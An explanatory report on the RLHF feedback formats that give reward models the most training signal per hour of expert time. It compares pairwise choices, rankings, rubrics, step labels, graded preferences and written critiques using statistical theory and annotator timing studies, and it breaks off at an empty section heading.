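# Which feedback formats give reward models the most training signal per hour of expert time

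## How expert judgements become a reward model, and what an hour buys

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgements to score or compare the outputs of another AI model. Developers use one because a language model in training produces far more text than anyone could read. People judge a sample of the text, and the reward model trained on those judgements evaluates the rest.

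Reward models are part of a wider method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect human preferences between outputs and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model (the "policy") so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

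Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied this recipe to language early on, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In one task, the model continued a passage of fiction in a given style. After about 5,000 human judgements, each a choice of the best of four continuations, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. But each continuation was only 24 tokens (word fragments) long. Collecting 5,000 judgements from experts is impractical when each output is a research report that takes a good part of an hour to read. With so few judgements available, the format of each one matters a great deal.

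When a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics and coding problems, developers can reward correctness directly and don't need a reward model. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call RLHF indispensable where no such check exists. Most research writing can't be checked this way.

### Five formats, one report

Suppose a developer asks an AI system to run and write up an alignment experiment (a test of whether an AI system behaves as its makers intend). The experiment tests whether training a chatbot on honest answers also makes it more honest on subjects the training left out. Report A is 30 pages long, and its headline result is a fall in false statements from 18% to 7%. But a careful reader will find on page 14 that many of the test questions are reworded training questions, which invalidates most of the result. Report B, a second attempt at the same task, has a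 much smaller effect and clean data. An alignment researcher reads both reports.

In a **pairwise comparison**, the researcher records only that B is better than A. The researcher may have chosen B entirely because of page 14, but the data doesn't include that reason.

A **ranking** orders three or more outputs for the same task from best to worst. Given two more reports, C and D, the researcher might rank all four as B, D, A, C.

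For a **rubric**, the researcher marks the report against a list of criteria, often specific to the task. Report A might get "test questions independent of training questions: no", "gives the uncertainty of the main result: yes" and "conclusion no stronger than the data: 1 out of 5". Developers can then combine the marks into a single reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes for rubrics that a language model applies. Someone has to write the list first, and if the expert does it, that takes expert time too.

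A **step label** is a judgement on one step of the work. Lambert gives the usual scheme as −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct. If the researcher divides report A into design, data, training run, analysis and conclusion, the labels might be 1, −1, 1, 0, −1. Each label applies only to its own step, so a sound training run can get a 1 even when the dataset is flawed. The steps in a mathematical solution often match its lines, but a research report has no such obvious divisions, so someone must decide where each step begins. A **span label** avoids part of that problem by attaching the judgement to a marked passage, here the paragraph on page 14.

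The last format is a **critique**, a written account of what is good or bad in the output and why. An expert might write, "Many test questions reword training questions, so the fall may be memorisation. Repeat the test on new subjects." *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "critique" differently, to mean a direct verdict on one output, often just good or bad, and classes written comments as "natural language".

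People find it easier to be consistent when they choose between answers or rank them than when they score them. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, a judge may be unable to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better. Ziegler and colleagues tried absolute numbers in early experiments and found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently. But choices are ambiguous. The choice of B over A fits the hypothesis that clean data matters equally as well as the hypotheses that shorter reports are better or that more cautious ones are. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that comparisons carry little information per label, so a reward model can credit the wrong feature.

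### From a choice to a score

The standard way to learn from choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every output a hidden quality score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores. If a and b are the scores of reports A and B, then

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose B has a score of 2.0 and A a score of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, e^−0.8 is about 0.45, and 1 / 1.45 is about 0.69. Experts should pick B roughly 69 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so choices alone cannot establish whether the two reports are both excellent or both worthless.

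Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain different verdicts on the same pair by assuming that each judge is perfectly consistent but adds a personal bias to the true quality of each output. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the differences between those biases have a particular bell-like distribution. The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to rankings by treating an ordering as a series of choices: the best of all the outputs, then the best of those left, and so on.

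A **scalar reward model** outputs one number per response. It is usually a language model with a small added final layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a score. In training, the formula converts the two scores of a pair into a probability for each possible choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the expert's choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.37 if the expert picks B and 1.17 if the expert picks A. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty over all pairs.

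A **generative reward model** writes an assessment before giving its verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, split that assessment into three decisions: which criteria matter, how the outputs compare on each, and how to combine the results. A label that records only the preferred output supervises only the third decision. In their experiments, training on final verdicts alone raised the share of correct verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. Also supervising the choice of criteria and the judgement on each raised verdict accuracy to 76.7% and criterion accuracy to 65.8%.

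This matters for the choice of format because marks on criteria and written reasons correspond directly to a generative reward model's outputs, whereas an ordinary scalar model needs them reduced to a number first. However, a large language model supplied the extra supervision in that experiment, so we don't know how many expert hours the same gain would take.

Whether a scalar or a generative reward model is more accurate seems to depend on how familiar the test material is. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained both on the same preference data. The scalar model did better on test data resembling the training data, and the generative model did better on unfamiliar data. They call the result preliminary. Their generative model output only the letter of the better response, with no written assessment, so reasoning in words cannot explain the difference. Their training sets, of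 40,000 and 400,000 samples, were also far larger than experts could label by reading reports. Still, unfamiliar material is normal in research, where each report may be on a new question. Developers already use generative reward models for work that is hard to check. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek reports using one to train its V4 model.

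### Where the hour goes

An expert's time on a judgement has two parts. The **reading cost** is the time needed to understand an output before judging it in any format. The **marginal cost** is the extra time that the format takes once the reading is over. So, for one judgement:

time = (number of outputs read × reading cost) + marginal cost

The table below applies this calculation to a short chatbot answer that takes 1 minute to read and a 30-page report that takes 60 minutes. All the times are invented round numbers.

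| Format | Outputs read | Marginal cost (minutes) | Minutes per short answer | Minutes per 30-page report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 60.5 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 4 | 2 | 61 |
| Rubric marks | 1 | 10 | 11 | 70 |
| Critique | 1 | 15 | 16 | 75 |
| Step labels | 1 | 20 | 21 | 80 |

Step labels take 14 times as much expert time per output as pairwise choices when the outputs are short answers, but only about a third more when they are 30-page reports. The gap shrinks because reading takes up most of the time for long reports, whichever format is used. In this example, a single pairwise choice between reports takes two hours and produces only a one-letter answer.

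Showing an expert several outputs for the same prompt also saves proportionally less time when the outputs are long. Ziegler and colleagues offered four continuations at a time so that one reading of the prompt would serve more options. Their prompts were 32 to 64 tokens long, longer than any continuation. In research, the task may fit in a paragraph while each output runs to 30 pages, so a fourth report adds almost as much reading time as the first.

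The sum is idealised, and it probably makes the detailed formats look better than they are. An expert who must label every step has to check every step, whereas one who only has to choose may stop at the first fatal flaw, so the format can change the reading time. Comparisons can also take longer than the sum suggests, since a researcher who read A yesterday may have to go back to it before choosing. However, the formats can be combined. Once the researcher has read A and B, a choice, a set of marks and a short critique each add only the time it takes to give them.

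### Three things that people call signal

So far the arithmetic covers only cost. The training signal from an hour of expert time is harder to define, because researchers use "signal" for at least three different quantities.

The first is the information in the label, measured in bits. A label that picks one of many possible answers can carry more bits than one that picks one of two, but noise reduces how much information it actually carries. When Ziegler and his co-authors made the same four-way choices themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The information may also be irrelevant. A critique that focuses on a report's typography contains plenty of information, but a reward model learns very little about research from it.

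A second meaning is accuracy in ordering a fixed set of outputs, using scores that a statistical model computes from the judges' labels. Sun and colleagues cite public chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of competing models. One arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. The organisers wanted a score for each of those 130 models and did not need to predict anything about others.

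Reward modelling is a different problem, and it involves the third meaning, the reward model's accuracy on new outputs. Sun and colleagues point out that developers typically compare each output only once, which gives half as many comparisons as outputs. That is too few to score each output separately. The reward model has to find features that good outputs share and use them to score outputs that no expert has seen. Even if an expert ranked 20 reports perfectly, the reward model could still score a new report inaccurately.

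The third quantity is the goal, so signal per expert hour here means the improvement in a reward model's accuracy on new outputs for each hour of expert time. Much of the evidence on formats doesn't measure this improvement. Work in statistical theory often counts bits, or the comparisons needed to order a set, and studies of essay marking check the order of a fixed set of essays. These results are relevant to the goal only if labels that are informative about the judged outputs also teach the reward model something that applies to new ones.

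As the policy improves, its outputs drift away from those the experts judged. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by collecting fresh judgements during training. On one summarisation task, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on judgements of the original model's outputs. On the simpler style tasks, however, the fresh judgements made no difference.

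Accuracy on new outputs is a proxy for what developers want, which is a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models, usually by having them pick the one correct response out of four, mostly on prompts that earlier tests had not used. Across 113 reward models, scores on the test correlated at 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 candidate answers. The scores were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. Low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models from the middle of the range upwards trained about equally good policies. Top-scoring reward models also often failed to improve a policy of a different lineage from their own, even when the two shared a base model and differed only in later training.

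Lai and colleagues found a starker case, in which two generative reward models scored within a percentage point of each other on three standard tests, but the policy trained with the first kept improving while the policy trained with the second collapsed. The second model more often reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, doing so in 59% of its correct verdicts on one test, compared with 40% for the first. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that for creative writing, judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set, but judges that answered at once trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. A learned model rather than human readers rated those policies, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

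## What statistical theory says each format can convey

The information in a label is the easiest kind of signal to calculate, because the number of possible answers limits it. An expert choosing among N possible answers conveys at most log₂(N) bits, so a choice between two reports carries at most 1 bit. K reports have K! possible orders (K × (K − 1) × ... × 1), so a ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits. Four reports have 24 possible orders, which gives a limit of 4.58 bits.

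Reading takes most of the time when reports are long, so the more useful figure is the ceiling per report read.

| Label | Possible answers | Ceiling (bits) | Reports read | Ceiling per report read (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.58 | 4 | 1.15 |
| Ranking of eight | 40,320 | 15.3 | 8 | 1.91 |
| Five step labels, each −1, 0 or 1 | 243 | 7.92 | 1 | 7.92 |
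| Ten yes/no rubric marks | 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Picking the best of four reports, the format that Ziegler and colleagues used, conveys at most 2 bits. Choosing between two reports conveys at most 1 bit, so both formats have the same maximum of half a bit per report. Ranking can convey more per report because the expert places each new report among all the earlier ones. The second report can go in two places, which conveys up to 1 bit, and the eighth can go in eight places, which conveys up to 3 bits.

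Step labels and rubrics can convey much more information because the expert gives several answers per reading. But the answers often overlap. If every good report gets ten yeses and every bad one gets ten noes, the ten marks together carry at most 1 bit. A critique has no fixed limit on the information it can convey, since nobody can list all the possible critiques in advance.

### How noise shrinks the ceiling

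Experts make mistakes, and mistakes cost more information than one might expect. Suppose that either report is equally likely to be the better one and that the expert picks the better one with probability p. The choice then carries

1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

An expert who is right 90% of the time conveys about 0.53 bits per choice between two reports. One who is right 70% of the time conveys about 0.12 bits, and one who is right half the time conveys nothing. So a single choice at 90% accuracy carries more information than four choices at 70%. Developers can raise accuracy with a majority vote, but it takes nine independent experts, each right 70% of the time, to reach 90%, and all nine would have to read both reports.

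A format that can carry less information at most may still convey more in practice if experts answer it more accurately. Ten independent yes/no marks at 55% accuracy carry about 0.07 bits in total, far less than one choice at 90%. A format's maximum doesn't determine how accurately experts will answer it, so comparing formats requires accuracy data from experts.

### When comparing beats scoring

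A mark out of 100 can convey more information than a choice between two responses (a maximum of more than 6 bits, compared with 1 bit), and the expert reads one response instead of two. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) works out when comparisons are nevertheless the better format.

The analysis assumes d items, each with a hidden quality between −B and B. A judge who scores an item reports its true quality plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σc. A judge who compares two items perceives the difference between their qualities plus a random error with standard deviation σo, and reports only which item seems better. This model of comparisons is the Thurstone model, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses a bell curve instead of a logistic one. The judges make n judgements in total, spread evenly over the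 items when they score and over all possible pairs when they compare.

The measure of success is the minimax risk. This is the expected squared error that remains when a statistician uses the best possible method and the true qualities are the hardest possible ones to estimate. Theorem 1 gives this error per item, for a large enough n:

scores: error = σc² × d/n

comparisons: 0.0008κ × σo² × d/n ≤ error ≤ (5/κ²) × σo² × d/n

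Here κ = Φ(2B/σo) × (1 − Φ(2B/σo)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. So κ is the chance that the best possible item beats the worst possible one, multiplied by the chance that it loses.

Both errors contain the factor d/n, so doubling the number of judgements halves the error in either format, and doubling the number of items doubles it. The ratio between the two errors stays the same as the data grow, so the choice of format depends only on the two noise levels and the range of quality.

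When two reports are almost equally good, a judge's one-bit choice between them keeps about 64% of the information about the gap in quality that the judge's own numerical estimate of it would have given. If one report is better by twice the noise (2σo), the choice keeps only about 13%, because the better report wins 98% of the time and around that point the rate changes little with the size of the gap. The bounds include κ because lopsided comparisons show which report is better but very little about how much better.

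The theorem does not establish where the threshold lies. The upper bound for comparisons is always at least 400,000 times the lower bound. Even when κ has its largest possible value of 0.25, the bounds guarantee a win for comparisons only if the noise in scores is about nine times the noise in comparisons. A follow-up paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), extended the result to a wider class of models but left the exact boundary to future work. In 2014, Shah and colleagues advised collecting a few judgements in both formats on items with known answers, estimating the noise in each, and then deciding which format to use.

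According to a well-known argument, however, comparisons should never contain more information than scores. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that no calculation on data can add information about what the data measure. Checking which of two scores is higher is such a calculation, and it can't be reversed to recover the scores from the comparison.

The inequality is correct, but it applies only to comparisons calculated from scores. An expert who compares two reports directly doesn't score each one and subtract. The expert may notice at once that one dataset is clean and the other is not, without deciding whether to deduct 20 marks or 40 for the flaw. Errors in the two formats come from different mental processes and can differ in size. In most of the tasks that Shah and colleagues gave to crowd workers, direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons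 derived from scores.

A more serious limitation for long reports is that the theorem compares the formats at equal numbers of judgements, not equal hours. Comparing two unread reports takes about twice as much reading as scoring one. With equal reading time, judges therefore make half as many comparisons as scores, and both bounds on the comparison error double.

### Which pairs to compare

Experts can avoid some of that reading by using the same report in several comparisons, but Shah and colleagues show in the 2015 paper that the error depends on which reports are compared. Comparing every report with one fixed reference report (a star) gives an error per item of order d/n, which is the best possible rate and the same as comparing all pairs. Comparing the first report with the second, the second with the third and so on (a chain) gives a worst-case error of at least order d²/n. Errors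 accumulate along the chain, so the relative scores of the first and last reports are very uncertain.

A star and a chain require the same amount of reading if the expert remembers the earlier report, because each comparison then adds only one new report. With 20 reports, either design takes 20 readings for 19 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 190 comparisons. The star is safer than the chain. But 19 comparisons would still leave the scores rough, since the error falls only with more judgements.

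The theory so far covers scores for a fixed set of reports. Extending it to new reports requires some account of what reports have in common.

### Rankings and the pairs inside them

The Plackett-Luce model gives every possible ranking a probability. If r₁ is the score of the report that the expert puts first, r₂ the score of the one in second place, and so on down to r_K, the probability of the whole ranking is the product, over every place i, of

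e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_(i+1)) + ... + e^(r_K)).

Each factor is the chance that the expert picks that report from those still unranked. With two reports, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

Take the four reports from the earlier example, with scores of 2.0 for B, 1.6 for D, 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C. The values of e^r are 7.39, 4.95, 3.32 and 1.49. The probability that an expert ranks them B, D, A, C is

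(7.39 / 17.15) × (4.95 / 9.76) × (3.32 / 4.81) ≈ 0.43 × 0.51 × 0.69 ≈ 0.15.

So the expert gives the correct order only about 15% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Suppose a learner knows the four scores but not which report has which. One ranking then provides about 0.54 bits of information, out of a possible 4.58. Splitting the same four reports into two separate pairs and choosing the better report in each provides about 0.28 bits in total. Ranking still yields about twice as much information from the same reading, but both amounts are small.

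A ranking of K reports implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise results, so a ranking of four contains six. These six results are not independent, although OpenAI counted them as six labels when it used RLHF to train InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. If B is above D and D is above A, then B must be above A, and that third result adds nothing. Six independent choices have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 form a consistent order. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as B beating D, D beating A and A beating B.

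Multiplying the six Bradley-Terry probabilities for the order B, D, A, C gives 0.11 instead of the correct 0.15, because that calculation assigns some probability to cycles, which no ranking can contain. One mistake can also affect several pairs. If the expert overlooks page 14 and ranks report A first, two of A's three pairs will be wrong.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse what a reward model can learn from such data. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, which in practice would be the output of a language model with its last layer removed. They compare two methods of estimating the weights from n rankings of K responses each. One uses the full Plackett-Luce formula, and the other splits each ranking into pairs and treats the pairs as separate choices.

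Both methods work, in the sense that the estimated weights approach the true ones as rankings accumulate. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for a fixed K, the error is at most proportional to

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The full formula is more efficient, meaning its estimates vary less across large samples. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full formula gave smaller errors as the sample grew, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four. Developers who already have rankings can therefore get somewhat more training signal from them by changing the training formula, without using more expert time.

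Zhu and colleagues did not establish how much a longer ranking helps. Their bound for the full formula has a factor of K⁴ inside the square root, so it gets worse as K grows, which they attribute to a loose proof. They also treat K as a small constant because people struggle to compare many things at once, and they cite a recommendation to ask about no more than seven. The 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues shows that when judges pick the best of m items, m changes the error only by a constant multiple, but it does not determine the best m. The theory therefore supports ranking a set of reports over comparing the same reports in separate pairs, but it does not establish whether adding an eighth report would justify the time spent reading it.

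The guarantee from Zhu and colleagues covers only combinations of features on which the compared outputs differ. If all four reports in every ranking have clean data, the rankings contain no information about how much clean data matters, so ranking four reports that differ in several ways can teach a reward model more than ranking eight that share the same strengths and faults.

### "Slightly better"

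An expert who has read two reports can easily also say how much better the preferred one is. Developers often ask for this rating and then discard it. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama team collected four grades of preference for its Llama 3 models, merged the top two ("significantly better" and "better") and dropped all comparisons with the two weaker grades.

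Liu and colleagues propose to turn each grade into a number between 0 and 1. A full preference for the first response is 1, a tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" is 0.75. The number has a definite meaning: 75% of the population would prefer the first response. If Z is the number and P is the model's probability that the first response wins, the training penalty is

−Z log(P) − (1 − Z) log(1 − P).

With Z = 0.75, the penalty is smallest when P is also 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores. The grade therefore sets a target for the gap. An ordinary choice sets Z to 1, so the penalty keeps falling however large the gap gets.

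Their theory rests on one assumption, which they call the wisdom of the crowd. For any pair, the average label equals the true share of people who prefer the first response. Suppose that share is 0.8. Judges who can answer only 0 or 1 must answer 1 in 80% of cases, so the variance of their labels is 0.16. Judges who can also declare a tie could answer 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. With the five values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it can fall to 0.01.

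Labels that vary less give a model less noise to memorise. Liu and colleagues analyse this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise and limits the gap between performance on training data and on new data. They prove that this complexity is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones for the same number of comparisons. They do not show how large the benefit is, and it could be zero.

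They also trained two small models on simulated labels, which came from a large reward model instead of human judges. On unfamiliar test data, going from two grades to five raised accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% for one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the other. On data resembling the training set, accuracy barely changed. The simulation favours graded labels because it drew the three-grade labels exactly as the assumption requires.

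Human experts may not satisfy the assumption. An expert might say "slightly better" because the improvement is small, even though 95% of colleagues would agree on which report is better. A research report may also have only one qualified reader, which leaves no other grades to average out that reader's habits. Even so, giving the grade takes a few seconds after two hours of reading, so even a slightly informative grade justifies the time.

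### Labels on steps

Five step labels can convey at most just under 8 bits, far more than one verdict on the whole report. But *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the advantage of step labels for training is much smaller than this difference suggests.

They consider outputs made of H steps, each with its own true reward. One dataset records the reward of every step, and the other records only the total for each output. A learner with only the totals can still guess the step rewards. It searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. Jia and colleagues prove that if the learner then uses this function to predict the average reward of a new policy, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most proportional to

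H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of outputs with totals, M is the number of candidate functions, and C measures coverage. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation and how often the policy that generated the data did.

Totals can reveal something about individual steps, even though an overrated step and an underrated step could cancel out within one total. The proof relies on outputs that pass through the same situation. For example, 50 projects might arrive at the same dataset by different routes and then continue in different ways. If a candidate function overrated some of the routes, its totals for those projects would be right only if it underrated every continuation by the same amount. But the same continuations also follow routes it didn't overrate, and those totals would then be too low. A function that gets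 nearly all the totals right must therefore get the parts nearly right too, apart from fixed amounts that cancel.

Long research reports fit these conditions badly. The theorem assumes that an output's value is the sum of its step rewards. Report A's labels were 1, −1, 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 0, the same total as a report with five neutral steps. But a sound training run doesn't make up for A's flawed dataset.

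Coverage is an even bigger problem. When a language model generates text word by word, the "situation" is everything written so far, and two 30-page reports almost never share it after the opening lines. The crossing routes that the proof relies on are therefore missing. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting their measure of coverage essentially reduces to a ratio for whole outputs, which can grow exponentially with length. A reward model might still recognise that two situations are similar, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

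There is also a catch in the conclusion itself, which is that learning from totals is no harder "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps. With the factor H^(3/2) in the error, the number of outputs that the bound requires grows with H³. Doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight. A theorist comparing polynomial growth with exponential growth can ignore that factor, but a developer paying experts by the hour can't. (This is an upper bound, so the real cost may be lower.)

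Jia and colleagues extend the result to pairwise comparisons, but the bound is multiplied by e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward on the Bradley-Terry scale. For V = 3, that factor is about 400. They describe exponential dependence on the range of rewards as a basic property of the Bradley-Terry model. As in the theorem on scores and comparisons, the cause is that a comparison with a near-certain winner provides little information about the size of the gap.

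Other conditions can reverse the conclusion. For learners that collect their own data as they go, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that totals are almost as useful as step rewards when coverage is good. But it also constructs problems where the number of attempts needed grows with the square of the problem's dimension if the learner has step rewards, and exponentially if it has only totals. Theory therefore supports no general rule for or against step labels, but the case for omitting them is weak for long reports with little overlap.

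### Written feedback

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that makes repeated attempts at a task and receives a comment after each one, but never sees its reward. The learner holds a set of hypotheses about what the task requires and, after each comment, discards any that the comment contradicts.

"Provably Learning from Language Feedback" introduces the "transfer eluder dimension" to measure how hard it is to learn from comments on one's attempts. This is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which, before each attempt, the comments so far are consistent with two hypotheses that predict clearly different rewards for it. Informative comments make the series short.

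The main example is a hidden solution with L steps, each with S possible versions. The reward is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. The table gives the order of difficulty for four kinds of feedback, illustrated with five steps and ten versions of each.

| Feedback after each attempt | Order of difficulty | With L = 5 and S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | S^L | 100,000 |
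| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 |

The problem works like a combination lock. A learner told only that its guess is wrong may have to try all 100,000 combinations. If it is also told which dial is the first wrong one, it can turn that dial until it is right, which takes at most ten tries per dial. If it is given the correct digit, it can set that dial immediately. The second row resembles a step label, and the third resembles a critique that includes a remedy, such as "repeat the test on new subjects".

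The exponential gap depends on the all-or-nothing reward, so it may not apply to experts judging research. They rarely judge a report as simply right or wrong, and their scores and comparisons usually contain some partial credit. If the learner were told how many of the five dials were correct, it could change one dial at a time and see how the count changed, and around 50 attempts would be enough. An ordinary score with partial credit would then do about as well as naming the first error. This is also why the result does not contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, whose totals include partial credit by construction. A correction's advantage over a pointer to the error does not depend on the all-or-nothing reward, but it is a factor of S, not exponential.

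The learner in this theory also has a different task from a reward model. It searches for one good answer to one hidden problem and gets new feedback on every attempt, whereas a reward model has to judge reports on questions that no expert has commented on. The comment about page 14 would greatly help the next attempt at the same honesty experiment. It would help a reward model judge an experiment on, say, a method for detecting deception only if the model learned the general lesson that test data should be independent of training data, and the theorem doesn't address whether it would.

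Finally, Xu and colleagues assume that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, and that the learner knows which rewards each hypothesis implies and can tell whether a comment contradicts a hypothesis. They also assume that comments on average fit the true hypothesis at least as well as any other. If the comments are random text, the difficulty is infinite and the learner learns nothing. They prove that learning from language feedback is never harder than learning from rewards, under conditions that require the comments to contain the information in the reward. An expert's critique may not meet this requirement, because it may omit the overall verdict.

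Comments can also be misread. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) treats each comment as evidence about a hidden constraint, and its method tests each interpretation before relying on it. On a film recommendation task with at most 20 evaluated outputs, the method succeeded 73% of the time, compared with at most 42% for methods that simply prompted a language model with the feedback. When some interpretations were wrong, it also did better than a method that accumulated constraints directly, provided that it could reliably detect contradictions. In research, though, testing an interpretation may mean asking an expert to read another report.

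### Assumptions about the expert and the learner

Every result here depends on a model of how experts err, and most of the models assume that errors are independent from one judgement to the next, so more labels eventually average them away. But if an expert consistently prefers reports with long literature reviews, a thousand of that expert's comparisons will all contain the same bias. The reward model will converge on the bias instead of on quality, while the calculated error keeps shrinking. In the 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues warn that results on real data can differ from their predictions when the model of the judges is wrong. Fatigue can also make the model wrong, since an expert may be less accurate on the eighth report of the day than on the first.

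The results also assume that the reward model can learn from the label. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the features are fixed in advance and the reward model learns only how to weight them. If no feature registers the overlap between test and training questions, no number of comparisons can teach the model to penalise it. An expert could name the problem in a critique, but a scalar reward model can't learn from the text.

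Even with the right features, a learner can fail where data are thin. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has. This happens because one action rarely appears in the data, so its estimated reward can be far too high by chance. If a method instead lowers its estimates for actions with little data, its loss shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. With few expert labels on long reports, most kinds of report will be rare in the data, so how developers use the reward model may matter as much as the format of the labels.

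## Experiments that time annotators in different formats

Under the theorem on scores and comparisons, the choice of format depends on how many errors people make in each and how long each takes. In 2014, Shah and colleagues measured both on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran seven experiments, each with 100 workers who earned 20 cents per task, and randomly assigned each worker to a scoring or comparison version. In the scoring version, workers typed a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the comparison version, they saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the higher number.

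To compare the errors, they turned the scores into choices by checking which of two consecutive scores was higher. They could count wrong choices on five tasks. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those tasks "error" means the share of answers on which workers disagreed with one another.

A year later, Shah and colleagues published revised figures for the same seven tasks. The table gives these, with the original figures in brackets where they differ. The item counts are from 2014.

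| Task | Items | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median seconds, comparing | Median seconds, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 17% (18%) | 98 | 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 20% (46%) | 84 | 144 (305) |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 8 | 40% | 42% (46%) | 316 (144) | 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 29% (31%) | 66 | 134 |
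| Quality of advertising taglines | 10 | 44% (29%) | 42% (31%) | 251 | 342 |
| Relevance of image search results | 20 | 31% (22%) | 35% (27%) | 105 | 185 |

The most striking result in the original table was for distances, where scoring had a 46% error rate and took 305 seconds, compared with 17% and 84 seconds for comparing. Most of that gap in errors disappeared in the revision, though comparing still produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and took 27% to 56% less time in all of them. The large differences in accuracy are for circles and piano notes. In the two tasks where workers judged written text (spelling and taglines), the formats differ by only two percentage points, in opposite directions, which gives little reason to expect experts to compare research reports more accurately than they score them.

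The times may make comparing look faster than it is, because workers who compared items may have given fewer answers. A worker who sees ten photographs in five separate pairs gives five answers, while one who scores them gives ten. Shah and colleagues don't state how many pairs they used. If each item appeared in only one pair, comparing took between 11% less time per answer than scoring (ages) and 47% more (taglines). In the ages task, the pairs did not link all ten photographs together. Nine well-chosen pairs would have been enough to do so, so there may have been few pairs. In the spelling, distance and piano tasks, the pairs did link all the items. If every worker saw the same pairs, there must have been almost as many comparisons as scores in those three tasks.

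Another analysis in the same paper avoids this problem. The researchers combined the answers of five random workers from each version, estimated the value of every item, and repeated this 100 times. They measured how well the estimated order matched the true one with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random order. Comparisons did better in all three tasks they could analyse: 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling, 0.55 against 0.09 for distances and 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes. Five people making comparisons therefore produced a better order in less time than five people judging the same items in the other version, however many pairs they saw.

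The distance result is doubtful, though. A tau of 0.09 means that about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order, which fits the original error rate for scoring but not the revised 20%. The 2015 paper repeats the estimate unchanged. The advantage for spelling is also uncertain, because the result varied widely between groups of five workers. In that task, estimates of the values themselves, as opposed to their order, were about equally accurate in both formats.

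### The cost of giving reasons

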